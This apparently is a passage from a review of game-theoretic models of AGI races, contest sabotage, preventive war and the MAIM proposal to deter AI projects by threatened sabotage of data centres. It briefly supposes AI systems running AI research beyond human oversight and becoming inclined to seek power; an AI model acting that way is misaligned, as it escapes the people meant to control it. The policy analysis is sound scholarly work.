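Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in a model from December 2025. In it, the leader deploys AGI and the follower does not. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, D the damage a disaster does to each side, I the cost of deployment and π the probability that the AGI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D.

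The expected damage cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever V is more than I/π. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", an actor deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

In an invented example, I is 1 and π is 80%. Leading beats following when V is above 1.25. If D is 10, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 3.75, so the suicide region extends from 1.25 to 3.75. At V = 2, an actor expects −1.4 if it deploys and −2 if its rival does, so it deploys. If D rises to 20, the region still starts at 1.25 but extends to 6.25, so a worse disaster makes more deployments bad for the world in expectation but doesn't prevent any of them.

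Tan makes a different assumption from Fudenberg and Koh about what a rival does when an actor waits. Tan treats the race as already under way, with the rival's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If one actor waits, the other deploys at once and with the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting can change the risk, because the leader's slowdown keeps the frontier safe until the rival catches up, and the rival may then choose to pace.

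Tan's threshold for deploying changes if the rival might also hold back. Suppose that if an actor waits, there is a probability q that its rival waits too, in which case nothing happens and both get 0. Deploying is then better only when V is above (I + q(1 − π)D)/π. This equals Tan's threshold when q is 0, but for any higher q it rises with D. With D at 10 and q at 50%, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2.5, so an actor that values AGI at 2 would wait.

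Tan's assumption is most plausible at the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy a finished system. It is harder to defend for the years before that, when each side is still deciding how fast to go. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe AGI rises with time spent on safety research, but the thresholds come from comparing deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. Tan leaves the question of how much waiting is worth to future work.

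The models also differ on how actors would respond to a limited disaster that served as a warning. Tan predicts that such a disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs, and that it could speed the race up if each side thought itself the safer one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evidence that the hazard is higher than firms had thought favours pacing. In the example, raising a constant hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make pacing possible where only racing had been stable.

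Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader that can see its rival is far from deployment can take time for safety work. But a laggard that can see the leader is close to success may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

### Waiting to learn

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a laggard would take such a gamble. In each period of the model, two states choose whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up with or overtake the leader. A state that doesn't wait can choose either a safer, less capable version or a more capable one, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

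Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard's behaviour depends on its capability and on how much it fears the leader's victory. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, it doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up, so the danger is lower while the gap remains. If hostility is high and the laggard is close enough to have a chance, it cuts corners to win, and the leader may take more risks in response. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard no longer has to gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which studied the same kind of race, participants also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

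A leader's pause can therefore reduce the danger by letting a hostile and capable rival catch up, but it can add danger if the rival was too weak or too relaxed to gamble. In this model, greater hostility either increases the risk of disaster or has no effect.

Safety research can increase the risk too. In an invented example, one version of a technology has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of disaster, while a more aggressive version has a 70% chance of winning and a 30% risk. For a state that values victory at 1 and disaster at -1.5, the cautious version is worth 0.35 and the aggressive one 0.25, so the state chooses the cautious one. If researchers reduce the aggressive version's risk to 20%, its value rises to 0.4. The state then switches, and the risk of disaster doubles. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The world becomes safer than it was at the start only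 if further research brings the aggressive version's risk below 10%.

They also find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when hostility is high. A state desperate to win would have chosen the aggressive version even before the improvements. For example, if it considered a disaster only half as bad as victory is good, the same research would reduce the risk from 30% to 20%.

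### Knowing how close a rival is

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state knows how capable the other is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) compare that case with two others, one in which each state knows only its own capability and one in which nobody knows any state's capability.

When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart. The laggard then has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear, so both compete less. But if they find that they are close, each drastically reduces safety to get ahead. Which effect matters more depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

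In the 2016 model of a race between teams, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, and better information increases the danger. When luck plays a larger part, giving up a little safety changes a team's odds only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in such races, and more dangerous only in highly decisive ones.

An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also considers the case where the losers' systems can cause a disaster. The more the losers' safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers are usually the competitors that were behind, which cut more corners, and because every competitor has an incentive to rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

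Each state in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can use information to judge its chances but not to respond if a rival breaks a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, openness helps mainly by making that response possible. Before revealing its progress, a government therefore has to consider whether its rival could use the information to hold it to an agreement, or only to see how little safety the rival must give up to win.

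## Models of sabotage and preventive attack

In economics, a contest is any competition in which competitors spend resources they cannot recover to try to win a prize. A competitor can spend these resources on improving its own performance, called effort, or on damaging a rival's, called sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give the example of John H. Patterson's National Cash Register Company in the 1890s. Some of its salesmen sold nothing and instead followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop, persuading customers to cancel their orders.

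### When sabotage beats working harder

In the standard model, a competitor's expected payoff is w + pΔ − c, where w is what a loser receives, Δ is the gap between winning and losing, p is the chance of winning, and c is the combined cost of effort and sabotage. The cost of sabotage includes hiding it and any punishment if it is discovered. A competitor keeps adding sabotage until the cost of a little more would equal the value of the resulting increase in its chance of winning. If one more unit of spending would raise its chance of winning by 3 percentage points through sabotage but only 2 through effort, it spends that unit on sabotage.

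A larger gap between winning and losing makes both effort and sabotage more attractive. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, finds that when employers reward workers for outperforming each other, narrower pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour. Some evidence also comes from Spanish football, where Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, whose work Chowdhury and Gürtler review, studied teams after the league increased the reward for a win. Teams fielded more attackers, but also fielded more defenders and committed more fouls.

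Sabotage is also more common in close contests. In British horse racing, handicaps that make the horses more evenly matched also make jockeys more likely to obstruct each other. Sabotage is pointless if one competitor is too far ahead to catch. Among competitors who can still win, the weaker ones may rely on sabotage more because they gain less from effort.

### Why the strongest rival is usually the target

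With three or more competitors, a saboteur has to choose whom to attack. It wins only if it outperforms the best of its rivals. If it expects one rival to beat all the others, damaging anyone else does not improve its own chances, so it should direct all its sabotage at that rival. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, likewise finds that abler members of an organisation face more attacks.

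If everyone except the last competitor receives a prize, however, the others target the weakest to avoid coming last. In a contest with several rounds, competitors may also eliminate a weak rival early.

A visible lead can therefore be a liability. In some multi-round models, competitors hold back early to avoid becoming targets later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect attacks, or the threat of attacks, to stop advanced AI developers from rushing ahead, which would make a large lead harder to achieve. They add that better cybersecurity might prevent such attacks, and that it is unclear what means actors would be willing to use.

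A leader could also hide its progress instead of slowing down. Chowdhury and Gürtler recommend that contest organisers conceal who is ahead so that saboteurs cannot identify the strongest rival. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness, because the information that allows firms to keep pace with each other also helps a saboteur choose a target.

### More rivals weaken the motive

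Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because the saboteur makes all the effort to damage a rival, while every other remaining competitor also benefits. If one of several equally matched competitors knocks out a rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100% in a race that began with two competitors, from 33% to 50% in a race that began with three, and only from 10% to 11% in a race that began with ten.

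Having more rivals can also weaken the motive to attack out of fear of disaster. In the earlier pause-or-race example, a paused actor that stops its only racing rival removes 20 percentage points of risk, but if two rivals are racing, stopping one removes only 10. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, so each actor may wait for another to attack. These problems disappear if one action hits every rival at once, such as cutting off a supply they all need.

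In most contest models effort is useful, so it is a loss when the prospect of sabotage discourages competitors. In a dangerous race, effort means speed, and discouraging it may be a benefit. Chowdhury and Gürtler make this point about lobbying, where fear of sabotage can reduce wasteful effort. But Konrad finds that the possibility of sabotage may also increase lobbying effort, so it could speed up a race. The models that Chowdhury and Gürtler review also assume that somebody always wins, which rules out a disaster that destroys the prize.

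Someone who fears the outcome can also obstruct their own side. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) models groups whose members can work to win the prize or sabotage their own group's efforts.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

An actor may attack because it expects its rival to attack first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears can reinforce each other. Suppose a householder and a burglar both have guns and neither wants to shoot. The householder may shoot for fear that the burglar will, and the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to.

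In one model in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Even after deciding not to attack, each side may do so by mistake or irrationally, and both know how likely this is.

If that probability is 20% for each side, deciding not to attack is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither side chooses to attack. Fear of each other adds nothing to the original risk of a mistake. If the probability is 80%, deciding not to attack is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. In general, if a lone attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, both sides in this model hold back as long as the probability of a mistake is below 1 − h. Above that threshold, fear makes war certain.

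A side can benefit from reducing its own ability to surprise the other. Suppose h is 0.8 and the probability of a mistake is 30%. This is above the limit of 20%, so both sides attack. If surprise attacks succeed only half the time, the expected value of attacking alone falls to 0.4, the limit rises to 60%, and both sides hold back. Schelling concludes that a side may do well to improve its enemy's warning system at its own expense.

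Fear can spiral if people act from nervousness instead of calculation. Suppose each of two people has a probability of shooting equal to 2 percentage points plus 0.9 times the other's probability. Both probabilities then settle at 20%, ten times the 2% they would be if neither person reacted to the other.

Calculation can have the same effect if the two sides do not know each other's motives. In an invented variation on Schelling's model, h varies evenly across actors from 0.3 to 1.05, and each actor knows only its own. About 7% have an h above 1 and attack whatever they expect the other side to do. Everyone else attacks if they think the probability of being attacked is above 1 − h. A 7% probability therefore leads actors with an h above 0.93 to attack too, which raises the share of attackers to 16%. The higher probability leads more actors to attack, and as this repeats the share rises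 to 27%, 43%, 64%, 92% and finally 100%.

Two actors with an h of 0.5 would leave each other alone if each knew the other's value, but here they attack. The spiral requires actors at every level of h. If everyone outside the most aggressive 7% had an h below 0.9, they would hold back unless the probability of being attacked was above 10%, and the spiral would not start.

### Preventive war and shifts in power

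A state may also attack because it expects its rival to become stronger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that this preventive motive does not explain a war by itself. War is costly, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to war, and an explanation also has to show why they fail to reach it. They may fail because states have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because of the commitment problem.

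*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes two states, A and B, dividing a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If p is 80% and d is 20%, these values are 0.64 and 0.16. Any division that gives A between 0.64 and 0.84 is better for both than war.

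A large and rapid shift in power can make such a bargain impossible to keep. Suppose the states divide the territory's income in each of two years, and A's chance of winning a war will fall from 80% to 20% after the first year. If A attacks now, it expects 0.64 a year, or 1.28 in total. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first year, even if B gives up everything to avoid war. In the second year, B needs to offer only 0.16 to keep A from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.16, so A attacks.

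Both states would be better off if A received 0.7 each year. A would get 1.4 in total, and B would get 0.6 instead of the 0.32 it can expect from war. But B would have no reason to keep paying once it was stronger. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, waiting could be worth as much as 1.4 to A, and it would have no need to attack.

Preemptive attacks can have a similar cause. If d is 20% and striking first gives either side a 70% chance of winning, a first strike is worth 0.56 to each, and no division of the territory can give both that much. Both would still do better with an even split than with a war in which neither has the advantage of surprise, but neither can be sure that the other won't strike first. Powell links both kinds of attack to disputes over things that affect future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A race for a powerful technology is similar, because letting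 a rival continue is a concession that makes the rival stronger.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence. It predicts a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems.

Knowing more about a rival does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more confident in 1939 that it could not accept Hitler's demands, which made war more likely. He also says a state may have a separate motive to attack because deterring a threat forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it. A state that would otherwise have to guard against a rival's programme indefinitely could have this motive even if the balance of power were not about to shift.

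### Adding sabotage to the invented example

In these models of war, the attacker fears its rival's strength. The pause-or-race example adds the fear of a shared disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an actor has paused while its rival races, which creates a 20% risk of disaster. The actor considers a disaster four times as bad as the prize is good (C = 4). It can try to sabotage its rival, with a 40% chance of success. Success restores the mutual pause, but failure makes the rival rush, which raises the risk to 35%.

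| What happens | Probability if the actor attacks | Risk of disaster | Actor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor leaves its rival alone | – | 20% | −0.2 × 4 = −0.8 |
| Sabotage succeeds | 40% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Sabotage fails | 60% | 35% | −0.35 × 4 = −1.4 |
| Average if the actor attacks | – | 0.6 × 35% = 21% | 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.4 = −0.64 |

Sabotage raises the actor's expected payoff by 0.16, before subtracting any direct losses from the attack. A 40% chance of recovering a half-share of the prize adds 0.2, and the rise in the total risk of disaster from 20% to 21% subtracts 0.04. An actor that cared only about avoiding disaster would therefore not attack.

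At these odds, an actor gains less from sabotage the more it fears the disaster. The gain falls to 0.1 when C is 10 and to zero when C is 20. If sabotage were certain to succeed, the gain would instead grow with that fear.

When C is 4, the actor benefits from an attack if its chance of success is above 32%, but the attack lowers the total danger only if that chance is above about 43%. Between these values, sabotage benefits the actor but makes a disaster more likely. The range narrows as C rises, because a more fearful actor gives the danger more weight relative to the prize.

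An actor that fears losing the race is more likely to carry out a dangerous attack than one that fears only the disaster. Suppose the actor also loses 1 whenever its rival wins safely. The original attack, with its 40% chance of success, now raises the actor's expected payoff by 0.57 instead of 0.16, although its effect on the danger is the same. The actor would benefit from attacking even if the chance of success were only 18%, and the risk of disaster would then rise to about 29%.

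### Acting on suspicion

The actor may not know whether its rival has paused or is still racing through a hidden programme. Suppose an attack on a paused rival is as likely to go wrong as an attack on a racing one, with a 60% chance of provoking the rival into rushing. Attacking is then worth −0.64 in either case. If s is the probability that the rival has a hidden programme, leaving it alone is worth 0.5 − 1.3s, so the actor should attack only if s is above about 88%.

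At exactly that level of suspicion, there is a 12% chance that the rival has done nothing wrong, and attacking it would raise the risk of disaster from about 18% to 21%. If the actor also loses 1 whenever its rival wins safely, it needs to be only 73% sure of the rival's wrongdoing to attack.

The prospect of an attack can lead the rival to pause. For a rival with C = 1, racing alone is worth 0.6 if nobody interferes but only 0.38 if it expects this attack. Pausing is worth 0.5, so the rival would pause if doing so prevented the attack. But if the actor might mistake a pause for a hidden programme and attack anyway, pausing offers less protection. This is one reason why *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a standing threat of sabotage stable only if countries have good visibility into each other's projects.

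### Attacking the follower or the leader

Sabotage also affects how careful the remaining competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model described earlier, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. The table starts with the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 and shows what happens when an attack reduces one team's capability before the teams choose their safety levels.

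| Damage to capability | Winner and its lead | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster | Original follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original leader, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Follower loses 0.1 | Original leader, by 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| Leader loses 0.1 | Original leader, by 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| Leader loses 0.35 | Original follower, by 0.15 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.3 |
| Leader loses 0.5 | Original follower, by 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 |

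An attack on the follower widens the lead, so the leader can be safer and still stay ahead. The follower also benefits, because in this model it would have lost anyway and now faces a smaller risk of disaster.

A small attack on the leader narrows the gap and forces the leader to be less safe, which harms both teams. A large enough attack puts the follower ahead, and the follower may gain from it, but the danger falls only if the leader loses more than twice its original lead. Contest theory predicts that saboteurs will usually target the strongest competitor, so attacks on the leader may be both the most tempting and the most dangerous.

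With more than two teams, an attack on the runner-up helps only until the third team becomes the main challenger. If the third team is 0.05 behind the runner-up, reducing the runner-up's capability by 0.1 increases the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.25 instead of 0.3, so the risk of disaster falls to 50% instead of 40%.

Sabotage may also increase enmity, which makes the leader less safe. If an attack on the follower widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. If enmity instead rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70%.

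The leader must also know that its lead has grown. In the version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, secret damage to the follower does not change the leader's behaviour. But a leader that knows someone has damaged its own programme will cut safety to compensate. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that a leader whose capability falls from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces its safety from 0.4 to 0.33.

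The model assumes that a leader uses a larger lead to be more careful. If the leader would be reckless however far ahead it was, weakening the follower would not make the leader more careful, and the case for obstructing the leader would be stronger.

### When obstruction lowers the total danger

Trying to obstruct a rival lowers the total danger if the average risk after an attempt is below the risk of leaving the rival alone. Let q be the probability that the attempt succeeds, a the risk after a success, f the risk after a failure and r the risk without an attempt. The condition is qa + (1 − q)f < r.

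In the invented example, r is 20%, f is 35% and a is zero, so q, the chance of success, must exceed 43%. If the rival can partly rebuild, or another competitor takes its place, a will be higher. When a is 10%, the required chance of success rises to 60%. When a is 20%, even an attack that is certain to succeed doesn't reduce the risk.

The rival's response to a failed attack matters just as much. If the rival does not speed up, whether or not it notices the attempt, f stays at 20% and any chance of lasting success lowers the danger. If the attack has a 40% chance of success, it lowers the danger as long as a failure has less than about an 89% chance of making the rival rush.

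Schelling argued that even a limited attack between nuclear powers carries some risk of all-out war, because neither side can fully control what follows. In the example, sabotage with a 45% chance of success reduces the risk of disaster from 20% to about 19.3%, so an additional 1% chance of an equally bad war would outweigh the benefit.

The margin is so narrow that a small error in judging the chance of success can reverse the result. An attacker that puts its chance of success at 45% expects to make the world slightly safer, but if the true figure is 40%, the attack raises the risk to 21% even without a war.

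## The proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threat of sabotage

In the invented example, even an attack with a 45% chance of success barely lowered the total danger. A threat can do better, because nobody has to attack if the rival believes the threat and stops. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a national strategy on this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

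### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that when a rival seems close to superintelligence, states will disable its project instead of waiting for it to succeed. States would have reason to do this whether or not the rival kept control of its system, because losing control would put everyone's survival at risk and keeping it might let the rival dominate everyone else.

A particular worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It would also leave humans with little oversight, so even allies of the state running it would have reason to worry.

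The threatened response is a series of increasingly severe acts: covert sabotage that degrades a rival's AI development, then open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that escalates one step at a time shows its resolve and gives its rival chances to back down. These attacks would mostly be preventive, not preemptive.

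Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. The projects' data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could reduce these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its work.

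MAIM also includes measures to prevent the standoff from becoming a war. States would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, explain how they would escalate, and share enough information to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying the centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

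Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state retaliates after an attack, while under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), it acts before its rival's project is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that a victim might not know whom to punish. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They present MAIM as a way to get through a dangerous period until states can verify each other's restraint.

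*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with the usual requirements of deterrence. The threatener must be able to recognise a forbidden project and have both the means and the will to attack it. The threatened harm must also outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must weigh the two when deciding what to do.

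### Seeing the project in time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two other MIRI researchers, defines breakout time as the time a country needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. Deterrence requires the other side to detect and stop the project within that time. If a breakout takes six months and detection takes four, only two months remain to decide on an attack, carry it out and find out whether it worked.

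MIRI considers it plausible that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would be too fast for the threat of sabotage to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, discusses other difficulties as well as speed. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but Arnold doubts that they reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Rivals may also spread their work across many sites and release false information to appear less advanced than they are.

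The resulting errors could be false alarms or missed threats. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. In another, American spies miss an important new design, so the United States doesn't respond.

An alarm from intelligence agencies can be weak evidence that a rival has a forbidden project. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the project exists, and the agencies raise an alarm 80% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After an alarm, the chance that it exists is only 31%. The paused actor in the earlier example needed to be about 88% sure before sabotage was worthwhile. A state that is terrified of missing a real project may attack on much weaker evidence, and a rival that expects this may strike first.

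Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help, because the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a threat to punish violations is not credible until the threatener can detect them, and inspections are supposed to provide that ability. The threatener could avoid this problem by threatening unrelated targets, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

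Ordinary espionage may provide a starting point for monitoring rivals' projects. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, visibility into these projects is probably high at present because frontier training uses many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. The regime also requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage it.

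### A line both sides recognise

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a forbidden activity is a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation on its own. MIRI objects that this is the last possible point to react. That point is also hard to identify, because AI already contributes to AI research and its share of the work grows gradually. A developer could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

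Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, creates other problems. Training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, which can improve considerably after the main training run, and a foreign government has even less information than they do.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the US power grid. Laws also restrain people despite using undefined words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but they expect continuing talks to clarify the limits. If talks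 fail, a state can use mild sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

The comparison with attacks on power grids holds only partly, because a state knows when it is attacking a grid, whereas a laboratory could drift into automated research without any single decision that its government recognised as provocative. Ambiguity about where the line is deters best when a cautious actor can stay well away from it, but in AI development that could mean giving up profitable and apparently harmless progress.

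MIRI therefore proposes limits on activities that are easier to observe, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. These limits would also leave more time to respond, but they would delay many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see a role for drawing the line earlier if recursion proves too close to superintelligence.

### Stopping a project or only delaying it

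Sabotage may not do enough damage. MIRI expects developers to notice interference with training and return to an earlier version of the model. Physical attacks would have to reach hardware spread over many places. According to the essay, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. These exercises are a small sample and reflect their designers' assumptions.

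Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and hardware do not depend on a few large data centres. As these improvements accumulate, developers will need less computing power to pass the current frontier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that states might run out of ways to sabotage each other as their defences improve.

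Researchers at RAND raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its programme whether it stops to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may decide that it has little to lose by carrying on.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and sabotage has an 80% chance of defeating it.

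| What the state expects | Value of trying | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage may defeat the project, with no further penalty | 15 | 0 |
| Sabotage may defeat the project, and the state then also suffers a penalty of 30 | −9 | 0 |
| Sabotage may defeat the project, but holding back earns a reward of 20 | 15 | 20 |

In the first row, sabotage would have to be more than 95% certain to succeed before it deterred the state. Deterrence theorists use the term "deterrence by denial" for a threat to make an action fail. The second row adds deterrence by punishment, a threat to make the state worse off than if it had never tried. MIRI concludes that denial would probably be too weak for MAIM and that states would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

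Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. If its rivals tied their worst threats to a recursion, it might choose a less dangerous route. If it kept fortifying its project after several warnings, its rivals would know much more about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue against such a response whatever the consequences.

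Delaying superintelligence is a more modest aim than preventing it. Whether a delay makes the world safer depends on how states use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a delay gives researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. But states in a hostile standoff might also train AI systems to overpower rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. They think it is unclear which effect would be larger.

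### Fear of disaster and fear of escalation

Even a state that could destroy a rival's AI project might decide that doing so was too dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique he wrote with two RAND colleagues. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

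A threat of sabotage is credible if the attack would prevent more harm than it could cause. The next table compares three possible responses to a rival's project, again with invented numbers. It covers only the shared disaster and a major war.

| Response | Reduction in the risk of disaster | Chance of causing a major war | How bad the disaster must be for the threat to be credible |
|---|---|---|---|
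| Covert sabotage | 3 points | 1% | More than 0.33 times as bad as the war |
| Open cyberattack | 6 points | 4% | More than 0.67 times as bad |
| Armed attack | 15 points | 20% | More than 1.33 times as bad |

A state that considers the disaster and the war equally bad would carry out either of the milder threats but not the armed attack. If it considers the disaster twice as bad as the war, it would carry out all three. The threat is therefore more believable the more the state fears the disaster relative to escalation. Fear of a rival's victory would add to the motive, as in the earlier sabotage example.

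Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore worry about fortified projects. If better defences rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles remain, and a threat to fire them at a nuclear power is the hardest to believe and the most dangerous to carry out. A state could also fire at a data centre because it mistakenly believes its rival has a secret project there.

The rival also has to know how afraid the state making the threat is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the main decision-makers must already believe in MAIM for it to work. A leader who thinks superintelligence is neither dangerous nor decisive will not expect anyone to risk a war over it, and may continue until the attack comes. A state that is itself racing towards superintelligence will also have trouble convincing others that it would fight to prevent a disaster, although they may believe it would fight to avoid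 losing the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to several of these doubts. Some critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* with Oscar Delaney, question whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and need little reason to include AI. They also dispute the RAND researchers' description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They see the threat as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression.

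They expect international norms to become more tolerant of such threats as governments realise what is at stake. There was little sign of this in September 2026, when a US think tank proposed military strikes on Chinese AI data centres. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, reports that the proposal was widely criticised as reckless.

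More broadly, Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by arguing that superintelligence makes conflict likely with or without it. On this view, without an organised system of threats, states would attack early and without warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race also increases the risk of nuclear escalation, and do not claim to know whether a race or a deterrence regime is more dangerous. But a public doctrine could add to the danger if it encouraged governments to prepare attacks they would not otherwise have considered.

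### What a state gains by holding back

A threat works only if the rival expects to be safe when it complies. With the penalty of 30 in the earlier table, trying is worth −9. If a state that holds back has more than a 30% chance of suffering that penalty by mistake, holding back is worth less than −9, and the threat no longer deters.

Rewards can partly replace penalties. In the last row of the table, the state holds back without a threat of wider punishment because restraint earns it more than the 15 it could expect from trying. MIRI recommends research on combining threats with inducements, including credible promises to share AI's benefits. It doubts that deterrence can be stable while neither the United States nor China is willing to accept an inferior position. Hendrycks and Khoja place more weight on mutual leverage. They think states would rather be in a standoff where they can see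 and disrupt each other's projects than in an all-out race.

Mazarr proposes reassuring rivals instead of threatening them. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other's progress and improves its intelligence gathering. Both countries would also make their societies more resilient and hide, disperse and fortify parts of their AI infrastructure. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes part of the system.

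Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI development, so it addresses the fear of a rival's victory much more than the fear of losing control of AI.

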